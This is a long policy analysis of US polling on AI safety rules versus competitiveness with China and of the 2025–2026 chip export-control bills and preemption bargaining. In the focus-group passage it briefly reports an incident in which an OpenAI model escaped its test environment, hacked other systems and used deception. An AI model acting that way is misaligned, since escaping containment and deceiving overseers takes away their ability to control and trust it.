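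The firm had found much the same in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. Majorities in each party preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. But most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. One question told respondents that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared advanced models "could create serious national security risks if released without review". Respondents chose between a focus on "AI opportunity", with no new review requirements, and a focus on "AI safety review". They preferred safety review by 69% to 19%. The split was 74% to 18% among Democrats, 62% to 23% among Republicans and 70% to 16%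 among independents.

Both options appealed to national strength, so the result doesn't clearly show that respondents put safety ahead of competitiveness. The safety option promised checks for cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and respondents weren't warned that a review might let China catch up.

Another question compared safety review to the approval of new drugs, and its argument against review cited red tape and slower American innovation rather than foreign competitors. Respondents favored review by 68% to 20%, and Republicans favored it by 64% to 24%. Warning about foreign competitors therefore seems to have been no more effective against review than complaining about red tape.

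When the same voters were asked for their main goal in AI policy, 71% chose "keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The institute got a similar result on 18 June from 1,023 likely voters, of whom 64% wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips when national security required it and 25% wanted to maximise exports (AI Policy Institute, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). Voters favour competitiveness much more when it means military advantage than when it means freeing companies to grow, so chip controls are more promising to pair with safety rules than a promise of growth.

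### Separating the parts of a policy

Each of these questions describes a policy with several features, so the answers can't show which feature people liked. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by varying the features at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

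Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- who would develop it, either governments or technology firms
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally

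A computer assigned the features at random, so safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to come from governments, and as likely to be international. Those other features balance out over thousands of choices. If people still pick safety proposals more often, it must be because of their purpose.

Respondents chose safety proposals more often than the others, by 12 percentage points (roughly 56% of the time against 44%). This gap understates safety's advantage in a direct comparison, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. Where the purposes differed, the figures imply that respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

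The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to be statistically significant. The preference was just as strong for warfare as for policing or the workplace, although respondents had read that AI could bring an advantage on the battlefield. Left–right ideology made no difference, but people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly.

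Lundgren and Tallberg varied what the proposals would do, and none of the proposals involved beating China. Their study is therefore better evidence of what people value in a rule than of how to win support for one.

### Who wants the United States to lead

The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (July 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on 22–28 June. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. The difference by age was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

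Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% were unsure. Advocates who argue that safety rules would shrink the American lead only slightly therefore first have to convince most voters that the lead exists.

RAND had asked 2,000 Americans a similar question in spring 2025, in a survey funded by its own income and gifts from donors. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). That figure is far higher than Pew's 43% mostly because the two organisations used different cutoffs. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers gives 77%.

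After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND also found that people who said they knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND concludes that many people want America to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, while worry about a Chinese lead comes from their general view of China. If so, an advocate who explains the technology may make listeners keener on American leadership without making them more hawkish. However, the finding is a correlation, and RAND's summary doesn't break down the results by party.

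### Does adding China to a safety message help?

Three questions in the AI Policy Institute's June survey come closest to a comparison. All three were about proposals to have advanced models checked before release, but the arguments in favour differed. The table shows the percentages for and against.

| Proposal | Supporters' argument | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
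| Government tests for national security risks | Catches serious risks before wide release | 59–23 | 56–28 | 65–18 | 56–21 |
| Formal safety review | Treats AI like other products that could affect public safety | 65–19 | 64–24 | 66–18 | 65–16 |
| Compulsory safety tests | Prevents large-scale harm and stops adversaries exploiting unsafe technology | 71–13 | 72–15 | 72–14 | 69–9 |

The question about national security got the least support. Republicans supported it about as much as the product-safety version, but support among Democrats was eight points lower. The question that combined public safety with foreign adversaries got the most support in every group. An advocate could easily conclude that the combined message works and that security alone lowers support among Democrats.

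The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The proposals differ, since the first question describes existing cooperation with companies and the third describes a bill in Congress. Critics in the first question warn of slower "American AI development", while those in the other two warn only of slower innovation. The third question comes near the end of the questionnaire, after several statements about losing control of AI. The institute's report mentions split-sample experiments, but the toplines show no smaller samples for these questions, so the same people apparently answered all three.

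A direct test would give one group a safety message and another the same message plus a sentence about China, then ask both the same question. If about 70% already support the rule, a researcher would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. The institute's groups were smaller than that. With support that high, there may also be few people left to persuade.

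None of these studies tested whether linking AI safety rules to national competitiveness changes support for them. Change Research and the AI Policy Institute measured support for rules, and Lundgren and Tallberg measured how a rule's features change that support. Pew and RAND measured how much people value leadership, without asking about rules. Zhang and Dafoe measured the effect of messages, but on views about military spending and cooperation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that a message about AI replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. So framing can change support for AI rules, at least among some people, but that message wasn't about China.

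Focus groups can suggest what a future experiment should test. On four days in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the best message started with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed rules. It mentioned China only at the end, in connection with stronger export controls on chips.

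In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals but not conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. This worked much better, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script and had no comparison group, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even in the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

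In focus group research reported by Engagious, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. These findings are encouraging for bills like Liccardo and Kiley's, but Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and a focus group can't show how common a view is.

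### How wording and sponsors affect the results

Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May and asked whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. About six in ten Republicans chose to act independently. In the AI Policy Institute's survey a month later, Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by 49% to 33%, even though the question warned that China might continue without restrictions. Fox News gave respondents a patriotic alternative to cooperation, whereas the institute asked them to support or oppose an agreement.

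The alternatives offered also affect support for domestic rules. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between banning new local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails. The institute got its highest figures, between 82% and 86%, by asking people to agree or disagree with statements presented without a counterargument. One statement was that losing control of AI is a serious risk and Congress should address it.

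The institute calls itself independent, but it titled its report on this survey *The AI Safety Majority*. The institute says that YouGov asked some of the same questions in 2023 and got similar results. That is reassuring about the sample, but it can't show whether the questions were fair.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also plays down party differences, calling them negligible and giving the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls. But the toplines show a 12-point gap on safety review against AI opportunity, and a 17-point gap on the choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation. Democrats favoured restrictions more in both cases. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in the sample, so a gap has to be about ten points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The nine-point Republican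 lead on national security testing is just below that threshold.

Other sponsors have their own interests. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned a poll on guardrails and copyright. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March that both were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology.

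The academic conjoint experiment found a smaller preference for safety than these polls. Respondents chose its safety proposals in about 60% of direct contests, whereas 78% of people who picked a side in the AI Policy Institute's question chose safety review over opportunity. The difference is partly because the conjoint covers seven countries, and Americans preferred safety more strongly than average. Its wording was also much blander and did not mention bioweapons. Both results favour safety, but the exact size of a majority in a poll on this subject means little.

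### What the 2026 exit poll shows about priority

The polling firm SSRS surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets in November 2026, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, while roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption and about as many did of the cost of living.

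Voters can name any number of major factors, so a question that allows only one answer is a stricter test of how much an issue matters to them. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten chose the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that only 3% named AI data centres in an October NBC News poll. It still argues that data centres influenced the election, because voters' main worry about them is electricity prices and the cost of living was the top concern in the same poll.

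Opponents of data centres won 39 of the 41 local ballot measures on the issue. But Democrats who featured it in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

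None of this measures how much voters prioritize safety rules for frontier models. A voter who is angry about an electricity bill may have no view on whether an AI lab should test its models for bioweapons risks. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction doesn't show how many will base their vote on AI.

### From voters to legislators

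The low priority voters give AI helps explain why legislators can ignore large majorities. A member who votes against a rule that 70% of constituents support may lose very few votes, while a company subject to the rule will remember who opposed it. The institute found 64% support for export controls on AI, including 72% of Republicans, but Nvidia and the White House had stopped Banks's first chip bill in 2025. Cruz and the White House had also pursued preemption, though only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

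Public opinion leaves room for a bargain over state laws. Half of the institute's respondents wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, and another 20% wanted states to be free to set their own rules. Someone in the first group could accept preemption as part of a federal safety law, though the institute didn't ask how strict that law would have to be.

Legislators also differ from the average voter. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did, though they were more willing to trust governments than technology firms to write the rules. Most members of Congress would belong to that group, so a survey of the public probably overstates how much legislators favour safety.

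A message about China could therefore matter more in Congress than among voters. Most Republican voters already tell pollsters they support safety tests, so the message has little room to raise their support. But a Republican senator who has built a career on opposing China may need a reason to spend time on those tests and risk a quarrel with party leaders over them. Finding out whether the message provides that reason would require interviewing legislators and their staff, or studying how legislators vote when the two issues come up together.

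## Chip export controls as a shared cause

China hawks who need persuading about safety tests may already agree with safety advocates about chips. Both groups want to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Hawks want to hold back China's army and industry, while safety advocates want fewer developers to be able to build dangerous models. They can vote for the same ban without trading anything or agreeing on whose reason is better. This makes the coalition easy to form, but it also gives safety advocates little bargaining power, as the worked voting example suggested, because hawks don't have to offer anything in return for votes they would get anyway.

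Such a coalition failed to get the GAIN AI Act passed in 2025. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. As of 5 December they had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983, using the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and bootleggers could reward the politicians who did.

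Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of support were more likely to last. The model also suggests looking for the influence of money in a rule's details, because people who profit from the rule care a great deal about them. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler later traced this requirement to an alliance between environmentalists and eastern mines, whose high-sulphur coal would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal from the west. The environmentalists got a strict law, but it required an expensive way of cleaning the air.

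Someone who profits from a rule may also sincerely believe in it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits commercially if they have fewer chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling them chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and has argued for years that advanced AI is dangerous. People outside the company cannot tell how much each motive matters, but the model applies whichever is stronger.

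### Do chip controls make AI safer?

The safety argument for export controls starts from the fact that chips are much easier to withhold than ideas. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule of January 2026 would have let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200. That is about twice the expected output of China's own factories for the year, and enough to train models as good as the best American ones. Without those chips, fewer developers can reach the frontier, and those already there have more time to be careful. Scott Alexander estimates that chip sales could reduce the United States' lead far more than safety rules would, which gives anyone defending those rules a reason to support the controls as well.

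Some people who worry just as much about AI think the controls make things worse, partly because China responds by making its own chips. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Washington can attach conditions to an Nvidia chip, such as a requirement to report its location, but not to a Huawei chip. Controls that succeed for a few years may therefore leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI later.

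The other reason is that Beijing treats the controls as a hostile act, and a government that thinks its rival is trying to cripple its industry is less likely to accept that rival's proposals for joint limits on AI. It is hard to know how much this matters, because Beijing would probably complain about the controls whatever it thought of AI treaties, and the two countries took steps towards a hotline in September 2026 while many controls were in force.

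A less-discussed difficulty is that export controls may give American AI companies more chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Transformer for *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that every advanced Nvidia chip TSMC can make has several willing buyers. If so, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer, often an American AI company. Safety advocates who mainly fear Chinese developers would welcome that, but those who mainly fear whichever developer is closest to superintelligence would, by supporting the controls, have helped it get more computing power.

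Whether chip controls count as a safety measure depends largely on whether the danger comes from the number of developers at the frontier or from the speed of the leading one. Controls plausibly reduce the danger from numbers, but they do nothing about the danger from speed and may add to it.

### How the right of first refusal worked

The GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence, would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to Americans before selling them to China or about two dozen other "countries of concern". It would not have banned exports. Congressional Record (2025) included an early version of the rule on 2 September, as the Senate prepared to debate the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks introduced it as a separate bill in November, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer.

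Under the November text, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted a licence to sell to a country of concern had to certify several things:

- It had announced the chips publicly and given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them.
- It had given preference to any American who wanted some or all of the chips and took material steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
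- It had no backlog of American orders, either for those chips or for comparable ones that used much the same production lines and supplies.
- It could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months.
- It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The Commerce Department had to refuse a licence to any company that did not certify all of this.

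Suppose a chip maker announces that it wants to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company, and an American start-up asks for 4,000 of them and pays promptly. The chip maker still can't send the other 6,000 to China if another American customer has an overdue order for a different chip from the same production line. This backlog condition was therefore much stricter than the right of first refusal that gave the rule its name. The rule would have delayed the sale by a few weeks in a glut, but in a severe shortage it would have worked almost like a ban.

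Nvidia said on X that selling its H20 chip to China did not affect its ability to supply other products, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out". Nvidia later qualified Huang's remark by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigns for AI safeguards, pointed out in a letter to senators that if Nvidia had chips to spare, it could serve its American customers first and then export as before.

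Nvidia also argued that the H20 was a different product from the chips Americans were buying, and a less advanced one. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that both kinds had the same components and came from the same factories, so Nvidia could make more of the better chips instead. The bill's drafters evidently agreed, since the bill counted backlogs for any comparable chip that drew on the same production.

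### What each supporter wanted

Banks called the rule an "America First" measure and wanted to keep American chips from helping China's armed forces. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation come closest to Yandle's Baptists, since neither sells chips or AI. Yet Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made no argument about AI safety in the group's letter, which he wrote with Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank. They called the bill "pro-innovation" and chips the "jet fuel" of American AI. They worried that start-ups and universities were at the back of the queue for chips, and that smugglers had reportedly got $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

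In Yandle's story, the Baptists supply the moral argument and the bootleggers hide behind it. Here, the campaigners with no commercial stake made the commercial argument. They had good reason to, because many Republicans in 2025 distrusted the word "safety". But this also meant that a senator could support the bill without hearing that advanced AI might be dangerous, and would have no obligation to people who thought so.

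The companies had more obvious things to gain. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* describes priority access to chips as the benefit for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft backed the bill publicly, while Amazon's cloud officials privately told Senate staff they supported it, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Anthropic also supported it, and Google and Meta took no position.

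Priority access to chips may not have been the main attraction, since a company with too little electricity gains little from getting chips first. Two weeks before the news of Microsoft's support, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had been short of space and power, not chips, for several years. Amazon's chief executive said much the same about power.

The bill also let a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centres in most of the world without applying for a licence. To qualify, a company had to protect the chips against theft and diversion, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10% and report on its compliance every year. Large American cloud companies could meet those conditions far more easily than small or foreign ones. investingLive (2025) reported that Amazon,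 Microsoft and Anthropic favoured this clause. As with the coal scrubbers, the details of the rule suited the companies that supported it. That doesn't prove the companies wrote them, since the rule on first refusal was in the Senate's papers more than two months before their support became public.

Most AI companies said little about the bill in public because they all needed chips from Nvidia, the company it would restrict. Yandle's model doesn't cover this motive. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line". Some observers thought Anthropic could risk speaking up because it also used chips from Amazon and Google.

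### Nvidia's attack on "doomers"

Nvidia could not easily tell Republican senators that keeping chips from China was a bad aim, so it attacked the people who supported a Republican bill to do so. The New York Times (2025) reported on 9 September that the company was portraying the bill as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", people who think AI might destroy humanity. Nvidia also compared the bill to President Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports, which the company said was based on "doomer science fiction". Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

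This was an attempt to split the coalition by making one half embarrassed by the other. If conservative senators thought effective altruists wanted the bill, they might drop it even though they still wanted to keep chips from China. The plan made some sense because politicians already associated AI safety with the Biden administration.

The campaign seems to have failed in the Senate. It reportedly shocked Republican supporters of the GAIN AI Act, and Banks went on Steve Bannon's podcast to defend the measure in nationalist terms. In October the Senate passed its defence bill with the Act included. Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the result doesn't show how many would have backed the chip rule alone.

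Nvidia's supporters had a better argument in competitiveness. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) warned that foreign customers would be reluctant to negotiate a purchase that an American buyer could take from them at the last minute. Public notices would also show foreign chip makers which sales were pending, and they could use that information in their own negotiations. Sellers could avoid these problems only by leaving the Chinese market to Chinese competitors. Because the bill defined a backlog by "commercially standard" delivery times, officials could also second-guess a company whose suppliers had caused delays.

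Brookings is right that the backlog test was vague. Its point about prices is weaker, because a seller with more customers than chips doesn't lose much when one customer hesitates. But it also cited Microsoft and Amazon executives who said that power was their real bottleneck, which counts against the idea that American companies need help with a chip shortage. Brookings discloses that both companies are donors, and its article opposed the bill they supported.

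The House's version of the defence bill did not contain the rule, so House and Senate negotiators had to decide whether to include it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted it left out because he thought the United States should keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips instead of driving them to Huawei. After lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, negotiators left the rule out of the final bill. In the same month, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20.

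The coalition had brought together hawks from both parties, safety groups and three large technology companies, but no one in it could stop the White House from privately getting a few pages removed from a bill.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the next attempt, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which treats advanced chips like weapons. The January 2026 version divided the chips into two groups.

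For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale to a country of concern. Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions under the similar law on arms sales, and that none has stopped a sale. That law still has some effect, because the State Department usually shows committees its plans informally and holds off if a senior member objects.

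The bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, and for new chips that fell slightly below the limit, as the H20 had been designed to do. It would also cancel existing licences for sales to China and, like the GAIN AI Act, exempt trusted American cloud companies from some of the licensing they face elsewhere.

Opponents again tried to separate Republicans from the bill's other supporters. Over two days, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it, two with the same typo. Several presented Mast's bill as a Democratic scheme. The activist Laura Loomer claimed that Hakeem Jeffries could use it to "greenlight" chip sales to China if Democrats won the House, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Her claim was wrong because the bill would let Congress block sales but not approve them. Sacks endorsed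 a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. Mast blamed Nvidia for the campaign, but no one has shown who paid for it, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

On 21 January the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The committee's Republican chairman had written the bill, so calling it a Democratic bill was unlikely to persuade its members. The vote is better evidence of support than any the GAIN AI Act had, because members were voting only on chips.

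### The Chip Security and MATCH Acts

Two more bills covered other ways China could get advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, by Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga, is aimed at smuggling and would require chips sold abroad to have location reporting or some other tracking system. Sellers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a forbidden buyer. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

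The MATCH Act, which Republican Pete Ricketts sponsored in the Senate, covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first ask allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their sale to China. If the allies refused, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. The restrictions would mainly affect ASML and Tokyo Electron, and they would slow China's efforts to replace the chips covered by the other two bills. That partly answers the objection that controls merely speed up Chinese chip making.

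Allied governments objected strongly. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, which cites Reuters reports. Global Times is a Chinese state outlet and has good reason to emphasize the dispute, but the officials made these remarks in public. American safety advocates who hope for international agreements on AI may need those governments' help.

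*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion article by a former member of Congress, opposes all three bills on competitiveness grounds. In 1998 Congress used the defence bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. The writer voted for this and now regrets it, because foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no American parts. The article argues that chip controls are having the same effect, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

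The satellite case is a fair warning about rules that also cover friendly customers. It applies less to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which bans sales only to a short list of adversaries and makes some sales to other countries easier. Huawei's growth is harder to interpret because export controls were not the only thing that encouraged it. The Chinese government also discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips, even when the US allowed the sales.

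### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

By mid-July 2026, all three bills were set to become part of the Senate's defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). A week later, the House passed its own version, without comparable chip provisions, by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran. The chip bills were therefore in much the same position as the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, with a place in the Senate's text but not in the House's, and the White House would have a chance to remove them in the final negotiations.

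Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, of diverting restricted chips to China.

The bills' sponsors responded quickly. Banks and Warren cited the scandal in a joint call for Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act. Ricketts cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in support of the MATCH Act, even though that bill does not restrict Nvidia's own sales. Jeffries promised to work to keep the restrictions in the final defence bill, and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, also supported adding them.

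The White House behaved differently from the year before. It did not endorse the bills, but it added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act against Chinese companies renting American chips in overseas data centres, and officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department issued its own rule against such rentals.

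Nvidia softened its opposition as well. At the end of November, it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that tracks the location of its chips. It also showed openness to government limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard called a notable shift. Nvidia had long resisted such limits, and its industry group had doubted that tracking would work.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person who had to agree. He approved all three bills on 3 December, shortly before opening a televised hearing at which Huang was the witness. Eastland reports that the bills changed very little in the negotiations. The main concession was to equipment makers, who would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

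It is unclear whether the proposed chip ban would be permanent. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A few days later, Eastland described a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-level chips. An 18-month ban would end in the middle of 2028, while Trump was still president.

The defence bill has other opponents. Twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Warren is one of them, so she may have to decide whether to support a package that contains her chip bill but also provisions she opposes. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that leaders have also considered joining the defence bill to a government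 funding bill so that both pass. Funding runs out on 11 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the chip bills will probably become law, but a last-minute deal could still change them.

### Was it the coalition or the scandal?

The coalition deserves the credit for the legislative progress up to the summer. Its members had written the bills, won a committee vote of 42 to 2 and secured places in the Senate's defence bill more than three months before reports about Huang's private life appeared. Congress therefore had finished proposals ready when the scandal broke. Without them, the anger at Nvidia might have led only to hearings and investigations.

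But the coalition had reached the same stage in 2025 and lost. The bills survived the final negotiations this time because the White House did not fight them as it had fought the GAIN AI Act. The scandal is the most likely reason it held back. Trump had just rescued Huang's career, so blocking three bills on chips for China a few days later would have looked terrible, and Nvidia was in no position to lead another lobbying campaign.

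Democrats had also won both chambers, so Republican leaders who removed the bills in December could expect them to return in January. Trump wanted money for the armed forces and the war with Iran, so Darrell West of Brookings thought the president would have to sign almost anything attached to the defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump and Nvidia also had less to lose from these bills than from the GAIN AI Act. Trump had often said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

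A single case isn't enough to separate these causes. I think giving the scandal all the credit for the last step would be too simple a reading of the dates. Even on the morning of Huang's testimony, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at no more than 65%.

### What safety advocates gained

If the bills become law, Chinese developers will find it harder to buy or rent the best American chips, and to make good substitutes. That would be real progress for anyone who thinks safety depends on having few frontier developers. The tracking requirement might be even more useful, because a government that can locate advanced chips has part of what it would need to check whether another country was keeping an AI agreement.

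However, the three bills would place no new requirements on American AI developers, such as testing models, publishing safety plans, accepting audits or reporting incidents. The burdens would fall on chip makers, foreign equipment companies and Chinese customers.

Proposals to put such duties on American developers made much less progress in the same year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required safety plans, incident reports and two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is still separate from the defence package. Trahan has been rewriting it to require audits and disclosures when AI systems help to build their successors, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*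 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner proposed a framework in July for testing frontier models before release. The three chip bills do not include it.

The coalition's membership explains the contrast. Amazon and Microsoft could support limits on Nvidia's exports because other companies would bear the costs, but they had no such reason to support audits of AI models. Hawks had got what they wanted without promising anything on safety. Safety groups had spent two years helping to pass a measure that both they and the hawks favoured, and by the time the defence bill was nearly finished, they could no longer bargain by threatening to withhold their support.

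## Trading safety duties for other policy goals

Safety groups had little to bargain with on the chip bills because the hawks could already count on their support. They have more leverage when a partner wants something that safety groups oppose. Most AI companies and many Republicans want preemption of state AI laws. Safety advocates would rather keep those laws, since Congress has not imposed safety duties on frontier developers. In 2026, members of both parties tried to write a bill that exchanged federal duties for preemption, but no such bill had become law by early December.

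### When a trade beats no bill

In the hypothetical 100-member legislature, 40 members want the Model Testing Act, which is worth +8 to each of them. Another 20, who advocate light regulation, mildly dislike the act, which is worth −3 to each of them. Having no bill is worth 0 to everyone. Preemption hurts the 40 and helps the 20, by amounts that depend on how many state laws it overrides. The numbers in the table are invented.

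| State laws that the package overrides | Value to the 40 | Value to the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All laws on how companies build AI | 8 − 10 = −2 | −3 + 9 = +6 |
| Only laws on the same subject as the act | 8 − 5 = +3 | −3 + 6 = +3 |
| Only laws weaker than the act | 8 − 0 = +8 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

Each group supports a package that it values above zero, so only the middle version passes, with 60 votes.

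But the value of having no bill can change. If the 40 expect an election to give them an even chance of passing the act alone, waiting is worth 4 to them, and they should turn down a package worth 3. If the 20 expect states to pass much harsher laws, having no bill will hurt them, and they should accept stricter testing in return for preemption.

A sponsor can also offer a side payment, which is a benefit from outside the dispute, such as money for a university's computers. The testing duty stays intact, and taxpayers cover the cost. But a side payment works only on people who want the benefit and have the power to block the bill.

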